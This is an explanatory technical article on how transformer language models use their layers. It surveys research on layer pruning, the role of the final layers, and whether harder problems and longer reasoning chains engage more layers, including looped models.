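Pruning permanently removes layers to make a model smaller and faster. *ShortGPT* (2024), by Men and colleagues, introduced a score called Block Influence, which ranks layers by the average cosine similarity between the vectors entering and leaving them. Pruning by this score removes the layers that change the vectors' direction least. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024), Gromov and colleagues removed half of a model's layers. This had little effect on the model's score on the MMLU exam but harmed its performance in mathematics.

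More recent experiments confirm the difference. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed a quarter of the layers from several models, then trained the pruned models on answers written by the originals. Llama 3.1 8B, pruned by Block Influence, kept about 90 percent of its original score on classification tests, but 63.4 percent on tasks that required it to write out an answer, such as mathematics and programming.

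These percentages slightly exaggerate the difference, because a model can score points by guessing on a multiple-choice test but almost none on tasks with written answers. On an exam with four options, a model that falls from 70 to 63 percent keeps 90 percent of its score but only 84 percent of its lead over the 25 percent expected from guessing.

Further training on the mathematics problems didn't fully restore the pruned models' accuracy. The pruned Llama model improved from 0.9 to 51.5 percent on GSM8K, compared with 79.3 percent before pruning. Qwen 2.5 7B improved from 2.1 to 65.2 percent, compared with 89.4, and Mistral 7B reached only 11.3 percent, compared with 46.1.

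Shrestha and colleagues also tested arithmetic without long answers. They removed one layer at a time, asked questions such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?", and checked only the first token of the answer. Removing certain layers near the middle of Llama 3.1 8B sharply reduced accuracy on 200 such questions, so the loss of mathematical ability is not just a result of errors building up over a long answer.

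Other abilities depended on particular layers too. Removing layer 23 of Qwen 2.5 7B caused many more unmatched parentheses in its code, while news summaries stayed about as good unless the model's writing broke down completely. Some early layers in Qwen and some deeper ones in Llama were hardly needed for any of these tasks.

Mathematics also depends on more layers when the model only has to choose an answer. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) removed layers one at a time from Llama 3.1 8B and found that more of them affected scores on MathQA, a multiple-choice mathematics test, than on the common-sense test HellaSwag. The drops in MathQA scores were moderate, at up to 6 percentage points for early layers, and continued into the middle layers.

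One likely reason Block Influence misses this damage is that it averages over ordinary text. A layer could turn the vector very little at most tokens on a web page and still make an essential change at the few tokens where the model has to add two numbers. A small change can also be essential if it points in the right direction. Measuring how much the layer turns the vector on arithmetic problems would help test the first possibility, but only removing the layer can test the second.

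Even much longer retraining may not restore what pruning removes. Shrestha and colleagues tested a public 4-billion-parameter model that Nvidia made by removing half the layers of Llama 3.1 8B and training the result on about 94 billion tokens. After further fine-tuning, it scored 23.9 percent on GSM8K, about half the comparison model's score. This is weaker evidence than their own experiments because Nvidia's model differed from the others in the amount of pruning, the choice of layers and the training data.

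### What the last layers do

In most dense models, the changes to the vector grow again in the last few layers. These layers can overwrite information that earlier layers stored for later positions, because few or no layers remain to use it.

Lad and colleagues propose that these layers sharpen the prediction by removing features that no longer help. Suppression neurons, which lower the logits of particular tokens, become more common near the end and eventually outnumber prediction neurons. MLP outputs also grow in norm towards the end in all 16 models they examined, and the predictions generally become more concentrated on fewer tokens. When they ran a block of five layers twice, the final prediction became more concentrated if the block came from the second half of the model.

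In some cases, however, the last layers make the prediction less concentrated. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* applied the logit lens to puzzles about family relations, which end just before a word such as "grandson". About two-thirds of the way through each model, the lens gave nearly all the probability to family words. In almost every model, the final layers then reduced this share and spread the probability over more tokens. The paper suggests that the last layers may correct overconfidence, as Lv and colleagues concluded in a 2024 study of factual recall.

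Training favors this kind of correction because it can lower the loss even when the top token stays the same. Suppose a model's top token is right 90 percent of the time and there is only one alternative. If the model always gives the top token a probability of 99 percent, its average loss is 0.47. If it always gives it 90 percent, the loss is 0.33. Researchers could test whether the last layers make this kind of correction by comparing the lens's probabilities with how often its predictions are right, before and after those layers.

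The two findings can both be true because they come from different text. Lad and colleagues averaged over a million tokens of varied text, where many predictions are still uncertain in the late layers and can still sharpen. The measurement on the family puzzles was taken at a single position, where the lens readout had already narrowed to a few words.

The last layers can also replace a correct answer with a wrong one. On the longest puzzles, the lens's top token was correct up to 50 percent of the time in the intermediate layers of Phi-4-Reasoning, a Microsoft model, but only 10 percent of the time at the end. The final prediction was often a blank line made of underscores. The researchers suspect this happened partly because they gave the model the puzzles as plain text, without the conversation format used in its training.

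## Do harder problems use more layers?

Pretrained models show little sign of using more layers for harder problems when researchers average over whole answers. When a single token has to give the result of several reasoning steps, some larger models need a few more layers for longer problems. The effect is clearer in models trained on the task and in some models that can repeat their layers.

### Unpredictable tokens and long calculations

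A token can be hard to predict without requiring much computation. After "The winning raffle ticket was number", even a perfect model could only guess. The answer to "What is ((7 + 5) − 6) × 3?" is certain, but finding it takes three operations, each of which depends on the previous result. The finding that nouns settle later than determiners mostly reflects predictability, so it doesn't show how a model handles a multi-step calculation.

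The number of layers limits how many dependent steps, each using the result of the one before, a model can perform before it produces a token. Each sublayer reads only what earlier sublayers have written at its own position or earlier ones, so a step that uses another step's result must happen in a later sublayer. A 32-layer model has 64 sublayers in sequence, so it can perform at most 64 dependent steps, and fewer if a step takes more than one sublayer. A longer text doesn't raise this limit, because it adds positions but no layers.

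The model can avoid this limit by writing out the steps. Once it has written "12" for the sum in the first bracket, that result enters the first layer at the next position, and every layer is available again. A fair test of whether harder problems use more layers therefore has to either stop the model from writing out intermediate steps or measure each token separately.

Longer problems may also need few extra layers, because a model could do some of the steps in parallel. It could combine a chain of eight family relations by merging neighbouring pairs, leaving four relations, then two, then one. This takes three rounds, while merging them one at a time takes seven. With pairwise merging, two relations need one round and ten need four, so even a model that used its depth well might show a difference of only a few layers.

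### The depth score

Csordás and colleagues looked for such differences with a depth score, which is higher if a model relies more on its later layers. They repeated their layer-skipping test, looking only at later positions in the answer, and averaged each layer's effect on the updates of the layers above it. This average is the importance $e_l$ of layer $l$. The depth score is the average layer number, weighted by importance:

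$$d = \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{L} l\,e_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{L} e_l}$$

If the four layers of a small model have importances 4, 3, 2 and 1, the score is 2. Reversing the order raises the score to 3.

Csordás and colleagues computed the score for competition problems from the MATH dataset, grouped by difficulty level, and for MQuAKE questions, grouped by the number of facts the model has to connect. Each group contained 20 random examples. In both Llama 3.1 8B and the Qwen 3 models, the score did not rise with difficulty or with the number of facts. They conclude that models process everything with a fixed amount of computation instead of solving subproblems and combining the results.

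However, the score can miss some deeper computation because it counts only effects on later positions. If a late layer completes the last step and the model immediately produces the answer, that layer's work adds to the score only if later tokens depend on it.

### Erasing a token's vector

Residual erasure tests which layers still need the information at a particular position. Csordás and colleagues replaced the vector at one position after layer $l$ with that layer's average vector over school mathematics problems, and left all other positions unchanged. They then recorded the largest change in the output probabilities at any answer token. If erasing a position after layer 20 doesn't change these probabilities, the later layers don't need the information at that position.

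In the calculation ((7 + 5) − 6) × 3, a model that worked through the steps in order could read the 7 early but might not need the 3 until the last step. Erasing the 3 should then still harm the answer at layers where erasing the 7 no longer does. Csordás and colleagues did not find this pattern. On a basic arithmetic question, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B needed all the tokens until about the middle of the model. The Qwen 3 models used the information for more layers, but the number of layers did not depend on which step a token belonged to. The results were less clear for a question that required connecting two facts, though there was again no sign that the second half of Llama did useful work on the question's tokens.

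These results come from individual examples, and they don't rule out that a model could copy all the numbers to the answer position by the middle layers and then do the calculation there, step by step. Erasing the original numbers after that point would have no effect, even though the model was still calculating.

### Common sense, school mathematics and competition problems

Hu and colleagues compared common-sense questions (HellaSwag), school mathematics (GSM8K) and a high-school mathematics competition (AIME24). They defined effective depth in three ways. The first is the layer where the average $c$ turns positive. The other two use the logit lens. One is the layer where the KL divergence from the final distribution falls below half its maximum, and the other is the layer where the overlap between the top five tokens and the final top five first exceeds 0.3.

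The table gives two of these measures for the instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 models, with layers numbered from 0. Each cell lists the values for HellaSwag, GSM8K and AIME24, in that order.

| Model | Number of layers | Sign change in $c$ | KL divergence halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | 16, 20, 19 | 21, 22, 23 |
| 7B | 28 | 17, 20, 18 | 25, 25, 25 |
| 14B | 48 | 27, 32, 30 | 40, 41, 42 |
| 32B | 64 | 43, 46, 43 | 60, 58, 58 |

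Hu and colleagues conclude that effective depth is largely the same for all three tasks. The differences are small but not entirely random. In seven of the twelve models, the sign change came one to four layers later on AIME24 than on HellaSwag, and it never came earlier. The KL measure came later on AIME24 than on GSM8K in eight models, usually by one or two layers, and it never came earlier.

Difficulty is only one possible explanation. The sign change shows no consistent difference between the two mathematics tasks, although AIME24 is much harder, so differences across tasks may reflect the contrast between mathematics and ordinary prose. The KL measure gave an earlier layer on AIME24 than on HellaSwag in all three 32B models. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the measures are unstable. For one 1.5B model, the KL measure puts the effective depth at layer 1 on GSM8K, compared with layers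 20 and 24 on the other tasks.

Four of the twelve models had been trained on long written solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. This training didn't increase their effective depth. On AIME24, the sign change came at layer 30 in both the 14B base model and its reasoning version, and at layer 46 in both 32B models. Hu and colleagues attribute the better answers of reasoning models to longer texts rather than to deeper computation at each token.

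### Family puzzles with one-word answers

*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* controls difficulty more closely. Each puzzle describes a chain of family relations and stops just before the answer, as in "Ana has a son called Ben. Ben has a sister called Clara. Therefore, Clara is Ana's". The answer, "daughter", is a single token, so the model cannot write out its reasoning. The chains contain 2 to 10 relations, with 100 puzzles of each length and no distracting details.

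The researchers applied the logit lens at the last position. In Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-Reasoning, accuracy and the total probability of family words began to rise several layers earlier on short chains than on long ones. In most of the smaller models, both measures began to rise at the same layer for every chain length. Those models solved few puzzles of any length, so they may not have learned a procedure that could take more steps.

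The researchers also used activation patching to see when information about a relation moves through the text. They took a story about brothers and sisters and replaced one relation with another, such as "father", so that the correct answer changed. They then copied one vector at a time from the original run into the changed one. The recovery score measures how far this restores the original answer:

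$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{changed}}}{\Delta_{\text{original}} - \Delta_{\text{changed}}}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the new one. Negative scores count as zero. If $\Delta$ is 4 in the original run, −2 in the changed run and 1 after patching, the recovery is 0.5.

A high score at the replaced word means its information has not yet moved to other positions, or the last position still reads it directly from there. A high score at the last position means the information has arrived. On longer chains, information generally left the replaced word at an earlier layer and, on average, reached the last position earlier. The paper concludes that pretrained models use more layers to combine information from longer chains. They do this by starting at an earlier layer, which would not show up in a measure of the last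 useful layer.

One weakness of this result is that longer stories about siblings are hardly harder. A brother's brother is usually another brother, so the model can ignore most of the chain. When the researchers repeated the test on stories with more varied relations, information still left the replaced word earlier on longer chains, but it no longer reached the last position earlier. The tests were also small, with at most 30 stories per setting.

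### Training on the puzzles

The effect was stronger after the researchers finetuned GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 puzzles. They compared full finetuning, which changes all the weights, with LoRA, which here added small trainable matrices only to the attention sublayers. Both methods taught the models to solve new puzzles of the same lengths as the training puzzles.

Accuracy rose at later layers for longer chains with full finetuning, especially in the larger models, but the layer where the answer appeared hardly depended on chain length with LoRA. However, patching showed that on longer chains both kinds of model started combining information earlier and finished later, so the lens alone detected only part of the change.

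Full finetuning raised perplexity on ordinary Wikipedia text above 1,000, so these models could no longer predict general language. They also lost accuracy on chains of 11 to 15 relations, while the LoRA models did not. The researchers suggest that a general language model cannot use all its layers for long chains because some are needed for other work, such as joining word pieces in the early layers.

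### Cosine results for longer chains

The same paper also measured $r$ and $c$, with mixed results for pretrained models. In the Qwen, Llama and Phi families, where $c$ differed at all between lengths, it tended to be closer to zero on shorter chains. In pretrained GPT-2 and Pythia models, it was sometimes closer to zero on longer ones. The pattern was much clearer after finetuning with either method. In almost all sizes of GPT-2 and Pythia, $c$ was then markedly lower on longer chains, so updates were less aligned with the stream.

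The relative update size $r$, averaged over all tokens, was slightly larger on longer chains in some of the middle and later layers. It was not larger at the last position, where the model has to answer. The names in the question appear only at the end, so one would expect most of the additional work there.

The researchers interpret a lower $c$ in the finetuned models as more novel computation. A low $c$ alone doesn't show this, because effects on different features can cancel. Lowering $c$ may also have little effect on how far an update turns the residual stream. With $r = 0.2$, lowering $c$ from 0.3 to 0.1 increases the turn only from 10.2 to 11.0 degrees. Longer reasoning chains also make the text longer, so the number of reasoning steps isn't the only thing that changes.

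### Why the studies disagree

The results disagree even within one model. In Llama 3.1 8B, the depth score doesn't rise with difficulty, but answers to short family chains appear in the lens several layers before answers to long ones. Both results can be right because the depth score measures how layers affect later positions, while the lens shows the prediction at the last position. The model could gather information at a fixed depth and still need more layers to reach an answer.

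Averaging over answer tokens can hide an effect that occurs at only a few of them. Suppose an answer has 50 tokens, and the model uses eight extra layers at the two where it does the calculation. The other 48 may be words such as "therefore", or numbers copied from the question. The average rises by only 0.32 layers.

Difficulty also means different things across these tests. A hard MATH problem may require an unusual idea rather than more steps, and a written solution can spread many steps over many tokens. HellaSwag and AIME24 differ in topic and format as well as difficulty, and topic may matter by itself. In the models Hu examined, the share of parameters above the average settling layer varied by a factor of up to 1.8 between subjects such as films and machine learning. The family puzzles keep the topic and wording constant.

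The flat depth scores are less conclusive because the samples are small. Twenty examples per level could reveal a large shift towards later layers but might easily miss a shift of one or two layers. The lens results for the family puzzles use 100 examples per length, which makes small differences easier to see.

Training also matters, though the effect of finetuning varies. When Csordás and colleagues finetuned Llama 3.2 3B on arithmetic, later layers became more important for later tokens. But when they used residual erasure on individual questions, the point at which the model stopped needing each number did not change significantly. The difference came mostly from the last one or two tokens before the answer.

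The family puzzles are the better test of whether models can adapt their depth, because they vary the length of the chain and isolate the answer. The results show that some pretrained models can use more layers for longer chains, but not that the number of layers grows in proportion to the number of steps, or that models adapt their depth in ordinary text.

### Tokens that late layers still revise

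Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, studied models that write long solutions. They counted the tokens whose predicted distribution is still far from the final one until the last layers, and called them deep-thinking tokens. For each token, they compared the logit lens's distribution $p_l$ with the final distribution $p_L$ using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$D_l = H\!\left(\frac{p_L + p_l}{2}\right) - \frac{H(p_L) + H(p_l)}{2}$$

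Here $H$ is the entropy. The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and largest when they have no likely tokens in common. A token counts as deep-thinking if $D_l$ first falls to 0.5 or below in roughly the last 15 percent of the layers, which means layer 31 or later in the 36-layer gpt-oss-120B.

The paper describes this as a strict notion of settling, but the measure marks only the first layer where a token's prediction comes close to its final distribution, so it can miss revisions in later layers.

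In one example, predictions of connecting words such as "and" often settled in early layers, while predictions of results after "+" or "=" settled in late layers. When the answer "13" appeared again, its prediction settled at earlier layers than it had the first time. This fits the idea that calculating a result takes more layers than copying it.

Chen and colleagues tested eight model variants on three mathematics competitions and a set of graduate-level science questions, with 25 responses to each question. They sorted the responses into five groups by their share of deep-thinking tokens and compared this share with accuracy. The correlation averaged 0.69 and was positive in 30 of the 32 combinations of model and test. The correlation between response length and accuracy averaged −0.59.

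These correlations are between five group averages, so they overstate how well the share of deep-thinking tokens predicts whether an individual response is correct. A positive correlation with accuracy is also not evidence that harder questions use more layers, because models usually answer easier questions more accurately. It could even mean that harder questions use fewer layers, if the groups with many deep-thinking tokens contained more of the easy questions.

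A voting experiment avoids this problem by comparing responses to the same question. Chen and colleagues generated 48 responses per question, kept the half with the largest share of deep-thinking tokens in the first 50 tokens, and took the majority answer. With gpt-oss-120B at its medium reasoning setting, this scored 94.7 percent on AIME 2025, while the majority answer from all 48 responses scored 92.7 percent and took about twice as many generated tokens. The improvement is less than one question on a 30-question exam. Comparing the result with a vote among a random half would show how much the selection contributes.

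The relationship reversed when the same gpt-oss-120B model ran at higher reasoning settings. It wrote longer answers and solved more problems, but a smaller share of its tokens were deep-thinking tokens. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model spreads its work over more tokens, so each one needs less revision. Longer solutions may also repeat more words and results, which would lower the share even if no calculation became shallower.

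When they replaced the lens with the cosine between each intermediate vector and the final one, the correlation with accuracy fell from 0.87 to 0.63 on AIME 2025 and from 0.90 to 0.17 on another competition, HMMT 2025. They kept the same threshold, which here meant an angle of 60 degrees from the final vector, and another threshold might work better. Still, a vector's closeness to its final direction seems to be a poor substitute for the lens's output.

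### Models that repeat their layers

An ordinary transformer has different weights in every layer. If it learns to add numbers in layer 10, it cannot reuse those weights in layer 20. A model that repeats its layers can apply one learned operation several times, which should make chains of steps easier to learn.

Csordás and colleagues tested this with MoEUT, a mixture-of-experts model that shares weights between layers. They trained MoEUT and ordinary transformers, each with 244 million parameters, from scratch on arithmetic. All of these models used more depth for later steps in a calculation, a pattern that most of the examples from the finetuned Llama model did not show. The effect was stronger in MoEUT, but the evidence is four examples that the researchers inspected by hand.

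They also trained versions to predict only the answers. The numbers in a random arithmetic question are unpredictable, so learning to predict them may take up layers that could otherwise help with the calculation. Without having to predict the questions, both kinds of model used more of their layers to process the answer. On multiplication and division problems longer than those in training, MoEUT's accuracy rose from 36 to 63 percent and the ordinary transformer's from 41 to 48 percent. When both had to predict the questions, MoEUT used more of its depth than the ordinary transformer but was less accurate.

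When a model chooses how many times to repeat each layer, researchers can count each layer's computation directly. In *Adaptive Loops and Memory in Transformers*, Frey, Shomali and colleagues (2026) let each layer repeat until a learned rule stopped it. Early layers repeated little and later layers repeated more. According to The Decoder's *Math needs thinking time, everyday knowledge needs memory*, the models had 12 layers and about 200 million parameters, and the training objective didn't penalise repetition.

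With up to three repetitions per layer, scores on mathematics tests were 22 percent higher than without repetition, and 6.4 percent higher than those of an ordinary 36-layer model that used the same amount of computation. Scores on everyday knowledge tasks hardly improved. Frey and colleagues improved those scores more with memory banks, which store information the layers can look up. These results suggest that additional steps help calculation more than recall, but comparing scores between tasks doesn't show whether the model repeats its layers more often on harder problems.

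*RecurTrace* (2026) compared hard and easy questions using a 1.7-billion-parameter model that repeats a block of three layers until a trained component stops the repetition. On MathQA, the model averaged 3.10 repetitions on hard questions and 2.50 on easy ones, a difference of less than two layers.

More repetition didn't always help. On the MATH dataset, the model scored 18.3 percent with eight repetitions for every problem and 19.1 percent with the best fixed number. When it could stop early, it scored 21.5 percent with an average of 1.88 repetitions. A model can therefore learn to use more computation on harder questions and benefit from stopping early on others, but this one had a component trained to decide when to stop, which ordinary transformers lack.
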